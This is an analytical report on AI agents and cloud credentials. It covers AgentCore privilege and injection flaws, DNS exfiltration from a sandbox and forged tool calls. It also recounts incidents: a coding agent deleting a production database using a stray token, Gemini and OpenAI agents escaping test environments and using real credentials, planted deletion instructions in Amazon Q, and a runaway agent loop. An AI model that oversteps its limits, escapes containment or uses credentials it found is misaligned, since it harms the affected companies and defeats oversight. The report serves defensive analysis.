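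BeyondTrust found similar routes in four kinds of AgentCore resource: ordinary agents, agents that use AWS's managed harness, code interpreters and managed browsers. For the first two, the InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand permission was enough, because it lets its holder run commands with full administrative rights inside the agent's microVM, and those commands can read the role's credentials. The model never receives the request, so its training makes no difference. Any policy that grants all AgentCore actions, such as AWS's ready-made full-access policy, includes this permission. Agents that identify their callers with web tokens instead of AWS permissions reject the command.

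In the test records from May 2026, code obtained the session token and then the credentials, so requiring version 2 of the metadata service did not stop this attack. BeyondTrust recommends an organization-wide rule that denies the permission to everyone except a short list of approved identities. It also recommends creating code interpreters and browsers without a role when they do not need AWS. Where possible, this is the better remedy because it leaves no credential to steal. An agent's own runtime must have a role, so the company can only limit what that role permits.

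An attacker with permission to create AgentCore resources can also create one with a powerful role and run code in it. AWS requires a separate permission to attach a role, as Zhu and Wang noted, but that helps only if the company grants it sparingly. BeyondTrust says that in practice this permission is often broader than the deployment needs.

### Package names and name lookups

Text from an outsider could also cause code to run in the interpreter. AWS's Python SDK has a helper that installs packages. The helper rejected package names containing certain dangerous characters, then inserted the remaining names into a command. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that the list of characters was incomplete, so a crafted name could add another command. AWS replaced the list with a stricter rule, but researchers at BeyondTrust found a way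 around that too. AWS fixed the second flaw in version 1.18.1.

An attack required a vulnerable version, an interpreter with a role, and a package name that the attacker could influence. The last condition is easy to meet if the agent takes names from a stranger's code repository or from text it has read. AWS now advises customers not to give the helper any untrusted or model-generated names. Checking names against a list of approved packages would have been safer from the start. The microVM's isolation held, but the credentials were already inside it.

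The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) describes BeyondTrust's test of the sandbox mode in Amazon Bedrock's interpreter. The mode was supposed to have no network access, but it allowed DNS queries, the lookups that turn a website's name into a numerical address. An attacker who controls the server that answers these lookups can use them to carry data out and commands in. The default was at fault, and a network rule that also covered DNS lookups would have stopped the attack. AWS considers the behaviour intended and tells customers who need full isolation to run the interpreter inside their own private network (VPC mode) and filter DNS traffic.

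### Tool calls that no model made

A harness normally runs a tool because the model has generated a call to it. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, founders of a company called Stealth, found several harnesses that did not check whether tool calls came from the model, and presented the flaws at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) explains that AgentCore's managed harness accepted messages in which the caller had included a complete tool call, then ran the tool without running the model. The caller had to be an authenticated user but did not need to manipulate the model.

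A forged tool call that bypasses the model is a serious problem for the argument that a robust model can be the main defence. Even a model that resists every injection cannot refuse a call that never reaches it, and a filter on the model's input cannot stop the call either. A fixed check on the tool's values would still have worked if it came after the point where the forged call entered. The Hacker News points out that an agent with no sensitive tools gives such an attacker nothing.

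Google's and Vercel's agent software had related flaws that could be exploited under different conditions, and both companies have released fixes. The researchers say a comparable shortcut was still present on 5 August in Strands, the open-source library that AgentCore's harness is built on. The shortcut is dangerous only in applications that let untrusted callers supply structured messages or alter the stored conversation.

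### How AWS responded

| Finding | Reported to AWS | AWS's response |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox mode allows DNS queries | September 2025 | Called it intended and recommended VPC mode |
| The starter toolkit's broad role | 17 November 2025 | Clarified its position on 28 January 2026 and added a warning to the documentation |
| AgentCorruption | 25 December 2025 | Moved to version 2 of the metadata service by February 2026 and fixed the excessive permissions in September 2026 |
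| Forged tool calls in the managed harness | Not given | Began rejecting them by 31 July 2026 |
| Commands hidden in package names | Not given | Fixed one flaw in version 1.6.1 and the other in version 1.18.1 |

The dates for the AgentCorruption fixes come from SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access*. According to Spcnet.it, the reduced role can no longer call other agents, read their private conversations or read freely from Secrets Manager.

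For much of 2026, AWS warned customers about broad default permissions, but the problem remained. Changing the default protects new customers even if they never read the warning, but it may not narrow a role that an older toolkit has already created. A team that deployed an agent before September 2026 should check the role itself. Mitigant reports that AWS users should now switch from the starter toolkit to a newer command-line tool.

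AWS has also published a broader remedy for agents that answer employees' questions. The agent sends the employee's identity with each request, and the database or document store refuses anything that employee isn't allowed to see. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes AWS's example, in which someone in sales can get customer contracts through the agent but not finance records. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, and it works even if an injection controls the agent. It would help the web-service agent less, because that agent is started by an alert and often has no employee whose permissions it could use.

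### An approved domain

A company can fix all of these faults and still have its data stolen. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, tested an internal AI assistant that managed a company's code repositories and its automated system for building and releasing software. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* reported the test in September 2026. The testers persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorized security exercise and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant then copied sensitive internal repositories and uploaded them to the testers' account.

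The company's network rule allowed connections to GitHub, so it did not stop the data from leaving through that site, which people outside the company also use. A company whose programmers use GitHub can hardly block it.

Keeping the company's credentials away from the model would not have been enough to stop the upload, because the testers supplied the credential for it. A broker would have helped if it were the assistant's only way to reach GitHub, because it would have attached the company's own key, which presumably could not write to the testers' repository. Narrow permissions might have limited how many repositories the assistant could copy, but it needed to read at least some of them to do its job.

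The missing control was per-request authorization of the destination account. A simple rule could allow uploads only to repositories that belong to the company. The list of these repositories is known in advance and seldom changes, unlike the account number on a new bill. But the rule would still allow uploads to the company's own public repositories, where anyone could read them, so it should also specify which repositories may receive private code.

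### How often attackers use these paths

A successful security test shows that an attack path exists. Testers may have tried many prompts before one worked, so the result is weak evidence of the attack success rate. It also does not show how many companies have the same configuration or how many attackers know about it. Some findings apply only to attackers who already have a foothold, such as Unit 42's compromised agent or an identity with the permission that BeyondTrust used.

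The companies that ran these tests also sell protection against the problems they found, so they have a reason to choose alarming names and worst-case examples. The technical findings are more credible than the names, since AWS changed its product or documentation in response to most of them.

Spcnet.it reports no known use of AgentCorruption by real attackers, which is only weakly reassuring because many companies would have had no record of it. By default, CloudTrail, the AWS activity log, records when someone creates an AgentCore resource, but not when someone runs commands or code in it. If the company turns on extra logging, CloudTrail also records who made the call and when, but not the commands. AgentCore keeps a separate log of commands sent to an agent's runtime. A code interpreter has no such log until someone sets it up, and BeyondTrust found no way to see what happened inside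 a managed browser session.

Some evidence suggests that attackers look for metadata credentials through AI software. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* describes a campaign Amazon observed on its decoy servers between 3 October and mid-November 2026. The attackers used AI agents to search public AI applications for keys, and some of their attempts used server-side request forgery against cloud metadata services. The listed targets did not include AgentCore, and Amazon could not verify every result in the attackers' own records.

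A company can count some of the attempts against its own agents with Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata*, which raises an alert when a prompt asks an AgentCore agent for credentials or metadata. The alerts include attempts that the agent refuses, so their count gives a partial estimate of $N$, the number of attempts in the loss formula. For the web-service agent, that estimate would probably be too low, because a stranger's instructions arrive in a log entry that the agent reads through a tool, and a rule that examines prompts may not detect them.

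## Incidents with real credentials

In six recent cases, agents used or exposed real credentials, or came close to doing so. Only one began with an outside attacker. In the other five, the agent was working on a task somebody had legitimately given it.

### A token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. A coding agent deleted the company's live production database on Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

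The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a storage disk) at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It searched for the API token it needed and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other operation on Railway's API. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation, which took nine seconds according to Crane.

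The volume's backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway then recovered the data. Its own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete and quotes Crane's 27 April announcement of it. The lasting harm was therefore about three days of disruption rather than the loss of three months of bookings.

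Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's scope could have been limited. Crane writes that nobody can limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available. He concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. In both accounts, the token allowed far more than its purpose required.

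The narrower tokens might not have been enough, though, because as Abdelwahab describes them, they are limited in where they work but not in what they can do there. A token for changing the production service's domains could presumably still have deleted that service's volume. Crane's proposal, a token limited to particular operations, would have prevented the deletion in either environment.

Crane also says that both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules told the agent not to do such things. When he asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. The model wrote this explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. One rule it quoted mentioned only git commands (git tracks changes to code), which shows how a written instruction can miss the dangerous case. In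 LogJack, the same model sometimes issued dangerous commands when given harmless logs, so an unrequested deletion is consistent with its behavior there.

A delay would have prevented most of the harm. Railway waited 48 hours before erasing a volume deleted through its dashboard, but it immediately erased volumes deleted through its API. It now applies the delay to both. The delay works even if nobody predicts the harmful request, but it only helps with deletions, not leaked secrets.

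### Credentials in public code

In May 2026, the security firm Irregular tested how well Google's Gemini could attack computer systems. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* explains that the model had to obtain information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and that Irregular had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. In one run, Gemini got into the real company's service by working out a password. In two others, it searched for the company's name, found login credentials for other companies in public code repositories, and used them to enter those companies' systems. Google says the model stopped each time once it recognized that the systems were real, and that the companies suffered no harm.

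Google's own account is less specific than the Wall Street Journal's report, which Google confirmed, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. A Google official told the BBC that Gemini had used "public information online and guessed credentials" to enter websites it took to be part of the test, according to KBC's *Google’s Gemini AI hacked three companies in security test*. A reader could easily conclude from this that the model guessed credentials all three times.

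Keeping every Google key in a credential broker would not have changed the result, because these credentials belonged to other companies and were already public. The PocketOS case is similar, although it happened inside one company. PocketOS never meant the agent to have that token, and a broker protects only the credentials that somebody remembers to put in it. A design that withholds its own credentials from the agent can therefore fail because of a credential that someone else left exposed.

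According to a commentary in SC Media, GitGuardian, a company that searches code for exposed secrets, found 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such secrets, but the second figure is easy to believe because a key works until somebody replaces it.

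Coding agents may be adding to the number of leaked credentials. AI-assisted code changes leaked secrets at twice the rate of changes written by people alone, according to *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. The tools may not be the cause, since less experienced programmers may both rely more on AI and be more careless with keys.

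An agent that can send any network request can use any valid credential it finds. For the web-service agent, that could be an old administrator key in a configuration file or one that an application printed in a log. The company should find and replace such keys, but it should not assume that it has found them all.

He and Yu's two rules against bypassing the broker still work when the agent finds a key. The first lets the agent reach the cloud interface only through the broker, and the second makes the cloud account refuse high-risk changes from any identity except the broker's. Engineers' emergency credentials are exempt from the second rule, so a copy of one in a forgotten file would be especially dangerous.

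PocketOS apparently could not have set the second rule on Railway. The workspace-wide restrictions that Abdelwahab lists covered only two network settings, not deletion. A rule on a company's own account also doesn't protect anyone else's. The companies that Gemini entered would have needed to use stronger passwords and replace leaked keys promptly. The testers could have prevented all three entries by blocking connections to the internet.

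### A configuration file sent to an AI service

Agents can also expose credentials without using them for anything harmful. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case that the security company NordLayer said its monitoring product had found. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. Under the project's written instructions, the assistant had to get a GitLab access token from a configuration file that also contained production passwords, a token for the company's human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

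The assistant needed one value from a file containing passwords, but it read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks. Each time, the contents went to the outside company that ran the AI model. The assistant then worked on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, so it retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. In that session it recognized the problem, wrote "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output", and recommended replacing the exposed passwords.

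No attacker was involved, and NordLayer does not report that anyone misused the passwords. The harm was that the company could no longer be sure who had copies, so it had to replace every exposed credential. Kenney and colleagues describe copies spreading through an agent's surroundings in the same way. The repetition was predictable because an assistant that starts each session with no memory of the last will follow the same instructions again, and here the instructions pointed to the file.

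Custody suits this case well. A broker could have attached the GitLab token to the assistant's requests, so the project would have had no reason to point the assistant to the file. But the assistant read the environment variables when the file was missing, so the other passwords would also have had to be stored where it could not read them.

In NordLayer's second example, an employee wanted an assistant to read internal documentation, but the company's approved connection appeared to block those pages. The employee asked whether a new API token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it did. A person created the extra credential in this case, probably for convenience, so an agent may gain a second route to a system without searching for one. This is a good reason to limit who can create tokens as well as where people store them.

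### A boundary that the agents broke

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they reached credentials on its systems. OpenAI was testing several models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their safeguards for the test, according to *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026). No outsider had manipulated the agents. In the other cases, somebody had left a credential within reach.

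OpenAI first attributed the intrusion to its models on 21 July. The models had reached the open internet through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI ran internally, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but it shared this software with the rest of OpenAI's research systems. At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and accessed production credentials and some internal data, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

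OpenAI had some warning before the incident. According to its technical report, agents used the same internal software in May to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised it, causing an outage. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. An operations team could make the same mistake by restarting a failed service without investigating why it failed.

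The incident bears on the strict design's assumption that the model cannot reach the broker, its keys or its policy. If the web-service agent and its broker both depend on the same internal package store or log server, a flaw in that shared software could give a sufficiently skilled model a route to the broker. The model could then change the rules, however good they were. This is an inference, since OpenAI's environment was built for testing attacks and had no such broker.

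The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concluded that the whole escalation ran through one piece of shared infrastructure with broader access than it needed. It recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials and strict limits on outgoing connections. It also advises companies to monitor the sequence of an agent's actions, because installing a package, looking up a credential and contacting an outside address can each look ordinary on its own. Narrower access would probably have limited how far the agents got, but it is less certain that it would have contained them, because they found a previously unknown flaw.

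### Planted instructions that failed because of a typing mistake

The one case with an outside attacker involved Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant installed as a code editor extension. In July 2025, someone added instructions to the extension's code that were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025).

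AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's automated build system used a GitHub token with too many permissions. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. Developers who installed that version received it from the official source.

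The planted code ran whenever a developer started the extension. It was supposed to call Amazon Q's command-line agent, but a syntax error made the call fail, according to *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. AWS inspected the code and concluded that it had not changed any services or customer environments. AWS replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

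The incident therefore caused almost no damage, but no security control prevented it. If the call had worked, the agent would presumably have used whatever cloud credentials each developer had on their computer. Some of those developers would have had permission to delete production systems. Nobody can say how many deletions would have followed, since the agent might have refused.

Unlike the stranger who wrote the log entry in the web-service example, this attacker altered the software around the model, so a filter on logs or web pages would not have examined the instructions. A narrower build token would have kept the attacker from adding them. A check on each deletion, run outside the developer's computer, would have worked even after the bad version was released.

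The same family of products had another flaw in 2026. SC Media reports that if a developer opened a malicious project, commands in its configuration files could run automatically and potentially send the developer's active cloud credentials to an attacker. AWS learned of the flaw on 20 April and released a patch on 12 May. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) adds that the developer first had to accept a prompt to trust the project. That is a weak safeguard for people who open unfamiliar projects every day. They would be safer if their computers held no valuable credentials.

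### An accounting agent in a loop

An agent can also do expensive harm with its own credential and ordinary requests. In its 2026 report on AI risk, Mandiant describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 high-cost API calls in under an hour. Help Net Security reports that this cost the company about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted ongoing business transactions.

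The calls cost about $3.33 each and came at more than four a second. A spending cap of $100 a day, like the one suggested for the web service, would have stopped the agent after 30 calls, or in about seven seconds, probably before a person could have finished reading an alert. The cap would also have halted the agent's legitimate accounting work, but the loop disrupted that anyway.

The seven-second figure holds only if something counts the cost of each call before it goes out. A budget set in a cloud provider's billing system works much more slowly. InfoQ (2026) explains that AWS checks budgets only when it refreshes its billing data, and that a call's cost appears there about a day after the call. It cites one practitioner's estimate that somebody with a stolen key could run up a $14,000 bill before the budget control took effect. The accounting agent finished its 15,000 calls in less time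 than that delay. A company therefore needs a counter in the broker or gateway that handles the calls, and should treat the billing budget as a second line of defence. InfoQ recommends alerts on the activity log, which records each call within minutes. For this agent, even a five-minute delay would have cost roughly $4,000.

### Which incidents become public

The public learns about such incidents only if someone notices and discloses them. Irregular told Google about the Gemini breaches in late July, but Google confirmed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google told the affected companies and federal authorities. It said it had not told the public partly because there was no damage, and argued that its safety checks had worked as intended, as ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms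 Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports. Those reasons are defensible for one company, but if every company applies them, the public record will consist mostly of cases that caused damage or that a journalist discovered.

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed its own testing records and found that its models had broken into real companies three times. Neither Anthropic nor the companies had known until then, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Companies with fewer security staff than Anthropic would presumably miss more.

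The disclosed cases are also less independent than they look. Engadget reports that Irregular's misconfigured tests led to incidents with models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It is informative that several developers' models behaved alike, but one tester's mistake gave all of them the opportunity. The Hugging Face intrusion is separate, since it started in OpenAI's own environment.

Almost everyone who reported these incidents has an interest in how they are seen. Crane wrote while his customers were still without their data, and blamed Cursor and Railway. Railway's reply also promotes its own agent products. NordLayer and Mandiant sell security services, and neither names the company involved, so nobody else can check their accounts. AWS's first bulletin on Amazon Q, dated 23 July 2025, described only an attempted code modification that had not affected end users. Two days later,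 AWS revised the bulletin and acknowledged that the malicious code had been distributed with the extension.

First reports can also keep circulating after they have been corrected. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written summary, lists "significant data loss", although Railway and Crane both reported that the data was recovered. Estimating the average damage $d$ from such entries would give too high a figure.

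The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody publishes how often agents use credentials without incident. To estimate the risk of giving an agent credentials, a company would need to divide the number of incidents by the number of sessions in which an agent had them. The six cases are compatible with one deleted database per thousand sessions, which would be alarming, and with one per hundred million, which might be a smaller risk than leaving the work to tired engineers.

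These incidents also provide little evidence about the strict design, because none of the accounts describes an agent that could only submit proposals to a broker, and nobody has reported poisoned weights in any of them. They are more useful for considering which missing control would have mattered.

### What would have stopped each case

The table gives a judgement for each control on its own. Hindsight makes these judgements too favourable, because it's easy to think of a rule against deleting volumes once an agent has deleted one.

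| Case | Custody | Narrow permissions | Per-request authorization | Spending limit | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Only if the broker had also held the stray token | Yes, with a token limited to domain changes | Yes, if no token could bypass it | No | High: both sides agree that the token allowed too much |
| Gemini | No | Not on Google's side, though the owners of the leaked credentials could have limited their use | Yes, if it covered every outgoing connection | No | High for custody, moderate for the rest |
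| Exposed passwords | Yes, if it had covered every secret on the computer | Partly, by making the exposed passwords less powerful | Possibly, with a rule on reading secret files | No | Moderate: only the vendor has described the case |
| Hugging Face | Probably not | Would probably have limited the spread | Uncertain, because the agents broke the boundary that such a check relies on | Probably not | Low |
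| Amazon Q | Partly: it could have protected cloud resources but not local files | Yes, with a narrower build token | Probably, for cloud deletions | No | High for the build token, low for the rest, since the planted call failed |
| Accounting agent | No | Probably not | Only if it counted calls | Yes, if it acted before each call | High, although Mandiant gives few details |

Per-request authorization looks strong in the table partly because each entry assumes every request passes through the check. In the PocketOS case, that would have required removing the agent's ability to call Railway directly, because a check added only to Cursor's tool list would have left that route open.

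An agent that works on a staging environment may have good reasons to delete a staging volume, so the owner might well have allowed that. The request contained only the volume's identifier, and the agent later wrote that it had never checked whether the volume was shared with production. To refuse the request, the check would have had to look up which environments used the volume in a record that the agent could not change.
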